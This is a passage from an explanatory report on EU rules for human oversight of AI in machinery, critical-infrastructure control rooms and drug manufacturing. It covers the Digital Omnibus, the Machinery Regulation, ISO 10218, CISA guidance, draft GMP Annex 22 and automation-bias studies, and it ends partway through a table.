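Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties take effect only once the EU has written them into the product law. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B in July 2026. Aviation is handled in a similar way. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven articles of the civil aviation regulation under which the Commission must now take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules.

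Little of the European Union's amended AI Act applies to high-risk AI in machinery beyond the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some closing articles that mostly amend other laws. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to the company that sells the camera system. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules also begin for other Annex I products.

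The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, such as assigning competent reviewers. Those duties would apply to the factory if the camera system were in a Section A product, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to recreate them for machinery. EU workplace-safety law still requires employers to train people who use work equipment, but it has no specific rules on overseeing AI.

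To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to adopt the delegated acts by about the start of April 2028, because Parliament and the Council each have two months to object and can extend that by another two. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft. If the acts are late, Article 14 will not apply in the meantime.

### What manufacturers may rely on until then

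Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that complies with harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal under the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption applies until the Journal cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation.

The presumption of conformity has little practical effect for now. The only AI Act standard cited so far covers quality management, and the one on human oversight is still a draft. The Machinery Regulation also doesn't yet contain the AI requirements that the delegated acts will add.

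Existing machinery standards do not cover all the requirements of the new machinery regulation, such as those on AI. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the regulation. The Commission will add restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement. A robot maker could then rely on an old standard for the robot's guards and brakes but not for the model that recognises people. The Commission's experts are also writing a non-binding guide to the regulation.

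A certificate issued under the previous Machinery Directive remains valid until it expires, but the manufacturer needs a supplementary certificate for any new AI requirements that apply to the product.

Without a suitable standard, a manufacturer has to make its own case that the machine is safe. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. For the camera system, that would mean following research on when such models fail to recognise people, such as when someone is crouching or half hidden by a pallet.

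### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and it already contains rules for some AI. Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) has special requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

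- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and those records must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The robot could learn a faster way to stack boxes, but not one that swings its arm over the walkway. A more general rule for all control systems forbids changes to settings, by the machine or an operator, that could create a hazard. So the camera system may not learn from a lack of injuries to let people come closer, and a worker may not shrink the protected area to a dangerous size to avoid unnecessary stops.

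This complicates the transfer of Article 14, which requires that a reviewer be able to disregard or override an AI system's output. In the benefits office of the earlier examples, that power protects applicants. In the factory, an operator who overrode the camera's decision to stop the arm could seriously injure a colleague, whereas an unnecessary stop would only reduce production. Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Commission can allow operators to stop the machine but not to cancel a stop.

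The regulation requires that the machine remain correctable but doesn't specify who makes the correction or how quickly. The requirement could mean that an operator must be able to intervene while a robot arm is moving, or that the manufacturer must be able to repair the software.

The manufacturer must enable the records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The same restriction applies to the log of safety-software versions, which covers five years after each upload. An inspector could use the records to find out whether the camera system detected a worker who was injured, but this provision gives neither the worker nor a safety representative the right to see them.

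Some of the regulation's general rules also bear on oversight. Designers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress, taking into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A manufacturer's plan to have someone watch the robot for eight hours in case the cameras missed a person would be hard to reconcile with that principle. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why in a way operators understand. For example, an arm might project its next path onto the floor, which would help a worker avoid the arm without having to supervise it.

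### When a system counts as self-evolving

The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and thinks the term extends far beyond what many technologists would assume. The phrase suggests a machine that keeps learning while it works. If Intertek is right, it could also cover the many camera systems that do all their learning before sale and change afterwards only if the manufacturer updates them.

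Whether a camera system is self-evolving affects who must assess it before sale. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of product that need an outside assessment. They include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. A camera system that was not self-evolving would fall into a less strict category, for devices that detect people. Its manufacturer could declare conformity itself, but only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Since existing standards cover AI only in part, many manufacturers will probably need an outside assessment anyway.

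Industry groups asked to postpone these assessments. Their paper, *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, argues that functional safety is part of a machine's basic architecture, so uncertainty about which products are covered affects how engineers design them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request and considers the categories clear enough. The missing definition weakens ETUC's claim about clarity, but it doesn't mean that dangerous machines should go without an outside assessment. ETUC is also right that an assessor can work without a harmonised standard.

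### Why a stop button ranks below a guard

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow the usual order of product safety. They must first design the machine to be safe, then add protective measures such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine, and only then rely on warnings and training. An emergency stop must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

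Reaction time is a large part of the reason. Suppose the arm moves at 2 metres per second when a worker steps into its path. A colleague at the stop button needs half a second to notice, half a second to decide and half a second to press it. The arm then brakes evenly and comes to rest in 0.3 seconds. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the time before braking, plus half its speed multiplied by the braking time:

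2 × 1.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.3 = 3.3 metres

The camera system might need only 0.1 seconds to send the same command. The table compares the two and adds a slower arm with the same brakes. All the inputs are assumptions, not measurements.

| What triggers the stop | Speed of the arm | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person presses the button | 2 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.0 m | 0.3 m | 3.3 m |
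| The camera system | 2 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| A person presses the button | 0.25 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.38 m | Less than 0.01 m | About 0.38 m |

An arm with a reach of two metres would probably have finished its swing before the button had any effect. Better brakes would hardly help, because the arm covers 3 of its 3.3 metres of stopping distance before they engage. If the worker is also walking towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes by another 2.7 metres while the colleague reacts and the arm brakes. The colleague would therefore have to start reacting when the worker was still 6 metres away and there might be no sign of danger yet, whereas the camera system would need a distance of only a little over a metre.

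The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the colleague is standing beside the button and looking the right way. Training might save a few tenths of a second, but slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second cuts the distance it travels by almost nine-tenths. This design decision makes the machine safer and human intervention more useful.

If a robot arm relies on cameras to detect workers and the model mistakes a crouching person for a box, the arm doesn't stop and nobody gets an alert. A reviewer can't correct such a miss in time, so oversight of the camera system has to happen mostly before and after the moment of danger. Someone has to test the system with people in different clothes and postures, read the records of near misses, and have the authority to take the robot out of service. A fence or a limit on the arm's force protects workers even when the model fails to recognise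 them.

### Supervising machines that move by themselves

The regulation applies the same reasoning to autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse. The truck must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a person is giving the truck orders remotely.

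Where relevant, such a machine must also have a "supervisory function", which the regulation describes as non-permanent remote surveillance. The supervisor receives information from the machine and must be alerted when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Even these actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. The supervisor is therefore on the loop and has fewer powers than a driver. These restrictions make sense because a supervisor who has been watching another screen may not know what is behind the machine.

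The truck must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. However, the function is a feature of the equipment, so it can be active while the supervisor is not watching. The regulation also sets no limit on how many trucks one person may supervise.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires of industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 the robot once it is installed for a particular job. The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

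The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop when something has gone wrong. A protective stop typically comes from a safeguard, such as a factory camera system. A normal stop ends ordinary operation and, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers press the emergency stop every time they want to clear a jam, it no longer signals danger.

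Other clauses cover speed monitoring and limits on the robot's stopping time and distance. An annex explains how to measure stopping time and distance, so a factory could replace the 0.3 seconds assumed in the example with a measured figure. Another clause covers the enabling function, usually a switch that a worker near the robot must keep holding for it to move. Letting go stops the robot, so the worker doesn't have to find a stop button.

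Part 1 covers several methods for robots that share a space with people. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as someone approaches. Power and force limiting keeps any contact gentle enough to avoid injury. With hand-guided control, a person leads the arm directly. An AI camera system would most naturally fit speed and separation monitoring, which depends on detecting people, but none of the headings in Part 1 mentions AI or machine learning. The standard can help a manufacturer show that the arm stops fast enough after a signal, but it probably helps less in showing that the model will send the signal when someone approaches.

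The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because only a specific application can be tested and approved as collaborative. For example, a robot arm that is harmless when it hands over a cardboard box could kill someone if it held a knife.

### The dispute over the change

Manufacturers' main argument for leaving Section A was that a company would have to show twice that the same machine is safe. *Q&A* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the two laws overlap on subjects such as risk assessment and reliability but define key terms differently. A robot maker might have to document one hazard in two ways without making the robot any safer. If AI standards were missing, it could also lose the option of certifying its own machine, and then struggle to find an outside body qualified under both laws. DIGITALEUROPE's figures on the shortage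 of such bodies are only indirect evidence about machinery, because they concern medical devices, where only about 20 of 44 assessment bodies planned to seek designation under the AI Act.

The AI Act already let a manufacturer combine the two sets of paperwork in one assessment. DIGITALEUROPE accepts that this saves some administrative steps, but objects that the assessor would still have to apply both sets of requirements in full. The Omnibus's preamble describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", but a few paragraphs later justifies the move of machinery on the grounds that the two laws might overlap.

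Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites a Commission figure of up to €319,000 in initial costs for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system, plus up to €150,000 a year. It also cites €600,000 from a study for the German AI Association, which adds compliance staff, certification and managers' time. After the deal, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) said the change eliminated up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. But the €600,000 is an estimate of the whole cost of compliance, not just the duplicated part, and the delegated acts will bring back many of the same requirements. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, reports a much lower Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional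 costs where a company can build on existing systems such as risk management. ZVEI thinks the true figure is higher.

The unions consider the change an avoidable risk. In Social Europe, two ETUC representatives imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can find out afterwards why the system failed, because it kept no record. ETUC fears that the AI Act's protections will be weaker by the time they reach the Machinery Regulation, and argues that borrowed standards cannot make up for this because they "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

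That last point is sound and is the strongest reason to watch the wording of the delegated acts. ETUC's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is less convincing. If the forklift's braking software counts as self-evolving, the regulation will require it to be able to record its safety decisions from January 2027, though for the authorities and not for the driver. The complaint about a two-year limbo also needs qualifying, because machinery would have had to wait until August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. The move added the risk that the replacement rules will be late or incomplete.

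ETUC also worries that the term "safety component" could be narrowed further. The forklift's braking system easily meets the current definition because its purpose is to prevent injury. But during the negotiations, the machine builders' association VDMA asked lawmakers to exclude components that a product needs to function. Under that wording, if a robot used the same cameras to find boxes and to avoid people, its maker could have argued that the cameras were not a safety component because the robot needed them to work. Lawmakers did not adopt the wording.

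Neither side has shown how the change will affect accident rates. The Commission has ordered a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, but the researchers told its expert group that national data are inconsistent and lack detail. Stakeholders at the same meeting wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident, and member states agreed.

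## Control rooms, critical infrastructure and drug manufacturing

Operators supervising a continuous process usually have more time to intervene than someone standing beside a robot arm, whose safety functions must act automatically. If a reactor slowly overheats, its operator may have 15 minutes to read the alarm, check a second gauge and open a cooling valve, which is long enough to prevent an accident. But one operator may be responsible for hundreds of measurements, and relies on alarms, and increasingly on AI advice, to know which need attention.

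### Which control-room AI is high-risk

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the AI system must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

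The same AI pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk in a city's water network but not in a small town's, if the member state has designated only the city's water supplier as critical. A provider may not know which customers are designated, because that status can be confidential. In response, the Commission says that a critical organisation can demand compliance in its purchasing contract without giving a reason.

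Under the draft, direct protection includes detecting abnormal behaviour, spotting worn parts that could cause an accident, and triggering a safe stop. Tools that only inform, organise or optimise do not count, nor do tools that serve only cybersecurity. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check; forecasting demand |
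| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; translating between a control centre and drivers | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Water | Measuring pressure in a drinking-water network; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |

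The draft's examples are hard to reconcile. Its general part treats detection as a safety function, yet it excludes the patrol robots from the high-risk category because they can only detect. It classifies a translation tool as high-risk, but not the outage-warning tool for grid control centres.

The Commission's draft excludes the outage tool partly because it is one precaution among several and a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not address missed warnings. If the tool has correctly warned of every outage for three years, control centre staff may stop looking for signs of trouble themselves, and a missed warning could then matter a great deal. The provider's documents would still describe the tool as one precaution among several. The draft also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances because the Commission sees no direct link between the tool and the harm,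 although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

The entry does not cover oil and hydrogen facilities or the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, which have their own safety law. Chemical plants are not on the list either, so an AI system there is high-risk only if it qualifies through Annex I, and a tool that only advises the operator usually won't. For many control rooms, the most important rules for overseeing AI are therefore ordinary process safety rules, along with voluntary guidance.

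### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in it in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places AI in the layers of the Purdue model, a standard way to describe a plant's computer systems:

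- Level 0 consists of sensors, valves and other field devices, which supply data for AI models.
- Level 1 consists of local controllers, some of which run small models that spot anomalies or keep equipment in a safe state.
- Level 2 includes the control-room screens, where AI can warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble.
- Level 3 covers the whole site, where AI can predict maintenance needs and recommend actions.
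- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies typically use large language models, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

The human role in oversight differs by layer. A model in a local controller may act before anyone could respond, so people have to test it and set its limits beforehand. At level 2 or 3, the operator has to notice a model's output among everything else on the screens. Although a language model on the business network can't move a valve, it can mislead the engineer who plans maintenance.

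CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can invent plausible but false information. In practice, advising may be hard to separate from deciding. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes a pilot at Port Arthur that began in October 2024 and added guidance on alarms in January 2026. The operator still decides what to do, but during a busy shift may simply follow the guidance.

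CISA warns that AI can raise false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also warns that operators who depend on AI may miss critical information because the AI missed it, and may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The process industries had limits for alarms long before they had AI advisers. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes (144 a day) as acceptable for one operator in steady operation. About twice that rate is the most an operator can be expected to manage. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more than ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes. A message that requires no action from the operator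 should not be an alarm.

An AI tool that raises alarms uses up part of this allowance. A model that checks a pump once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks would produce about 14 false alarms a day, or a tenth of the operator's allowance. Ten such models would use all of it with false alarms alone.

False alarms also make true ones harder to believe. If the pump develops a fault once a month, the operator will get about 432 false alarms for every true one, even though the model is right 99% of the time when the pump is healthy. CISA therefore advises plant owners to compare a system's false positives with how often the real problem occurs. The engineers could set the model to report only the clearest signs of a fault, but it would then probably miss more real faults.

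### How much credit an operator's response gets

In layer of protection analysis, a common process-safety method, analysts estimate how often a hazard will arise and how often each independent safeguard will fail, then multiply the figures. When the safeguard is an operator responding to an alarm, they usually assume that the operator will fail to respond correctly at least 1 time in 10. They use the 1 in 10 figure only if the alarm is clear, the operator has training and enough time, and the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the hazard. They can assume a much lower failure rate for a well-designed automatic shutdown, such as 1 in 100 or even 1 in 1,000.

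The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a vessel overheats dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 harmful events a year

If the operator comes to rely on an AI adviser and now fails 4 times in 10, the result is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The table adds two cases.

| Case | Hazards a year | Chance that the operator fails | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
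|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| The operator relies on the AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| The operator relies on the AI, which also halves the number of hazards | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| The failed sensor causes the hazard and also blinds the AI and the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

A plant could have half as many hazards after installing the AI and twice as many accidents. Because the operator responds less effectively, the AI would have to prevent three out of every four hazards to keep accidents from increasing. Managers could easily miss the increase because they would see the process running more smoothly every day, while the accident rate might take decades to become clear.

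An operator who acts only when the AI gives a warning is not an independent safeguard, so an analyst who counts the warning and the response as two safeguards could also underestimate the risk. If each fails 1 time in 10, treating them as independent gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 100, but the true rate would be no better than 1 in 10. An automatic shutdown that depends on neither would still reduce the risk by its full factor.

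The failure rate of 4 in 10 is invented, and a good adviser might instead lower the rate to 1 in 20, which would halve the number of accidents. Only measurement can show whether an adviser raises or lowers the rate.

### What people did with AI advice in a simulator

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted alarm list. A second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority. The other two had on-screen procedures and ranked alarms, and one of them also had an AI adviser. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so the results may not hold for experienced operators.

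The adviser detected faults early, told the participant what might happen and gave a shortened list of steps for the situation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) explains that the panel's AI could identify the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and that participants had to acknowledge a suggestion before following it.

All participants faced three faults. In the easiest, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and they had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, during a flood of alarms.

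With both tank faults, people who had the AI reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and set off fewer alarms than those who had only the on-screen procedures. In the reactor scenario, where an operator would most need help, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. This may be partly because the AI's developers had considered it infeasible to model the whole plant and had built a narrower model for this scenario.

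The share of people who failed did not change significantly in any of the three scenarios. This is weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because the analysis included only 21 people in each of these two groups, so even a fall from eight failures to four would not have been statistically significant.

Ranking the alarms by priority, which needs no AI, reduced failures in the reactor scenario. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 times in 100. But Amazu and colleagues made 31 such comparisons between the groups with and without ranked alarms, so this single result needs confirmation. It is still a good reason for a plant to rank its alarms before buying an AI adviser.

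In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), the same team reports what it observed during the sessions. Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they were short of time, and so least able to check it. Others skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to fix the fault. Some tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, but stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict.

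During the alarm flood in the reactor scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. A stop button could meet every legal requirement and still be easy to confuse with another button.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found that the adviser improved performance and reduced mental workload, but they warn that operators may become less aware of the situation as they come to depend on its guidance. Participants had an hour of training and an hour of scenarios, too little time to show how far awareness would decline at a real plant, where operators might work with a reliable adviser for years. The experiment gives some support for the claim that good advice speeds people up,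 but none of its three scenarios was designed around wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often people would catch bad advice.

### Keeping operators able to take over

In section 4.1 of its guidance, CISA recommends keeping people in the loop, especially for critical operations. If an AI system only gives advice, a plant can put the system's recommendations through the same approval process as any other change. CISA urges more caution when the AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The plant should then require a person to step in when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees with the AI.

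CISA's guidance also advises owners to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop. The Yokkaichi plant's second period, when the AI moved the valves itself, would not easily fit that advice, although fixed limits and independent interlocks reduced the danger.

CISA expects human oversight to keep operators in practice for an emergency, but it can do so only if they still do some of the work themselves. Accepting 96 recommendations a day doesn't give an operator that practice. In its section on training, the guidance more usefully suggests teaching operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In the plugged-sensor example from the Yokkaichi column, an operator with that habit would check the second gauge.

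CISA also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the AI or an operator moved a valve.

In section 4.2, on failsafes, CISA says that an AI system should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. The plant's safety procedures and incident plans should cover the new ways the AI can fail, and the incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. CISA also calls for thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control.

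It matters whether the plant falls back to manual control or to a conventional controller. An AI controller is most likely to cross such a threshold when the process is behaving strangely, so an operator who takes over by hand then gets the column in its most difficult state, perhaps after months without adjusting a valve. Falling back to a conventional controller first would give the operator time to work out what is wrong, but only if the plant has kept the old controller in working order.

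Operators also need to know when to switch the AI off. Brian Ashcraft of Dow told Chemical Processing that an operator who can't explain what an AI adviser is doing "is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. This rule is sensible for a plant that runs well without the adviser, but it becomes harder to follow as manual skills fade, or if managers count every hour without the AI as lost production. CISA suggests that supplier contracts give buyers the power to disable AI features. It also recommends tools that explain an AI system's output, but considers it an open question whether they are good enough for these environments.

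### A reporting tool at the wrong site

Drug manufacturers have long used written procedures and recorded checks, but these can fail to catch AI errors. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes one such case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

A European drug company built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from its approved procedures or expected results. The tool read a description of the deviation, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team had to approve every classification, and each proposal looked reasonable.

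During a periodic review, the company compared several months of results by site and found that the model had rated all of one site's deviations as low or medium risk. Some should have been rated high. The model had learned from data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation report lacked words the model had learned to recognize, such as "sterile", the model rated the deviation as low or medium risk.

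The quality team had very little chance of noticing. Suppose 10% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk. A run of five reports with none in that category would happen 59% of the time, while a run of 60 would happen by chance only about once in 550 times. Even a run of 60 would only be grounds for suspicion, because packaging might really be less risky, and somebody would have to reopen the reports to find out.

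The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is a better remedy than telling the quality team to be more careful, because the reviewers could have spent twice as long on each report and still found most of the classifications plausible.

### What draft Annex 22 requires

The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice set out how companies must make medicines and control their quality. A proposed Annex 22 would add rules for AI. It is separate from the AI Act, which does not list drug manufacturing as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which ran from July to October 2025, covered the annex together with revised rules on documentation and computerised systems.

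The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, it allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input, and it excludes generative AI and large language models. For less critical work, companies may use generative AI if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

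Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft apply when a company has tested a model less because a person makes the decision with the model's input. The company must include that person's responsibility in its documented description of how it will use the model, monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. Depending on how critical the task is and how much testing the model has had, people may have to review or test every output.

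Pharmaceutical Online describes this as a trade in which a company can test the model less if it monitors the person more. The trade is attractive because testing the model requires so many cases. To be 95% confident that a model misses no more than 1% of high-risk deviations, a company would need about 300 known high-risk cases, and the model would have to catch all of them. A site with 20 such cases a year would take 15 years to collect them.

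But a company also needs a large number of model errors to tell whether a reviewer misses more than 1% of them, and a good model makes very few. Bhandari considers monitoring the reviewer harder than testing the model, since most teams have much more experience of testing software than of showing that somebody reviews consistently. Drug makers do have one precedent, in that they test the people who inspect vials by eye, using sets of vials with known defects.

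Clause 4.3 adds a requirement that the standard set for a model be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. A company therefore has to measure how well its people do the job now, and few companies can do this from their existing records. The measurement might reveal errors the company didn't know about, such as a quality team having misclassified 8% of deviations for years.

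The company with the misclassified deviations was already checking every output, which is the strictest form of review in clause 10.5. Other parts of the draft would have had a better chance of exposing the error. Scilife, a quality-software company, says the draft requires separate performance figures for subgroups and monitoring for inputs that differ from those the model was designed for. Separate test results for packaging would have exposed the gap before the tool was used there. The draft also suggests that a model could mark a case as "undecided" when its confidence is low. That would have helped only if the model's confidence had been low for the packaging reports, and a model that treats missing words as a sign of low risk may classify such reports with high confidence.

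### The state of the annex in December 2026

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The European Medicines Agency had received about 1,300 comments and expected to finish by the end of the year.

The main dispute is over the exclusion of generative AI. Many commenters opposed banning a technology outright and preferred rules based on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. Before the agency's workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026, GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the agency was reassessing the exclusion.

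If the final text allows language models in critical work, that work will have to rely more on human review. A model that always gives the same answer to the same report needs to be tested on it only once, but a language model may classify the report correctly one day and wrongly the next, so a good test result is weaker evidence about its next output. The argument against a ban is that it could also exclude a language model that performs better than the people now doing the job. Clause 4.3 offers a way to compare them.

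Until the annex takes effect, companies must follow the existing rules on computerised systems in Annex 11, which do not specifically address AI. Regulators can already act against companies that misuse AI. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing, according to Scilife.

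## How often reviewers accept wrong AI output

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people advice that contains known errors and counting how many errors they accept. The results vary widely. Clinicians reading knee scans followed the AI in about a quarter of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right on their own. Inexperienced radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms gave a wrong rating about four times in five.

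### Early research in flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more events than the others when it failed to alert them, and many followed its advice even when the gauges contradicted it. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologists' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

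Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these errors in 2010 as a problem of attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling, and they can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

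*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the worst results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so wrong advice probably reduced accuracy by less than the full gap.

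Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

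Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In an experiment in China, the AI system made the errors itself. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked the same 200 knee MRI scans for a ruptured ligament twice, once with the AI and once without, at least 14 days apart. They made 290 wrong diagnoses with the AI. In 132 of these, the AI was wrong and the clinician was right without it, so the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors to automation bias.

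The total behind that share is small. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, and the AI led them to correct 833 diagnoses but misled them in 132. The published breakdown of all 8,000 readings can be used to calculate how often the clinicians' final diagnoses were wrong in each situation.

| AI's diagnosis | Clinician's diagnosis without AI | Share of all readings | How often the clinician was wrong with AI |
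|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | 0.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 3% |
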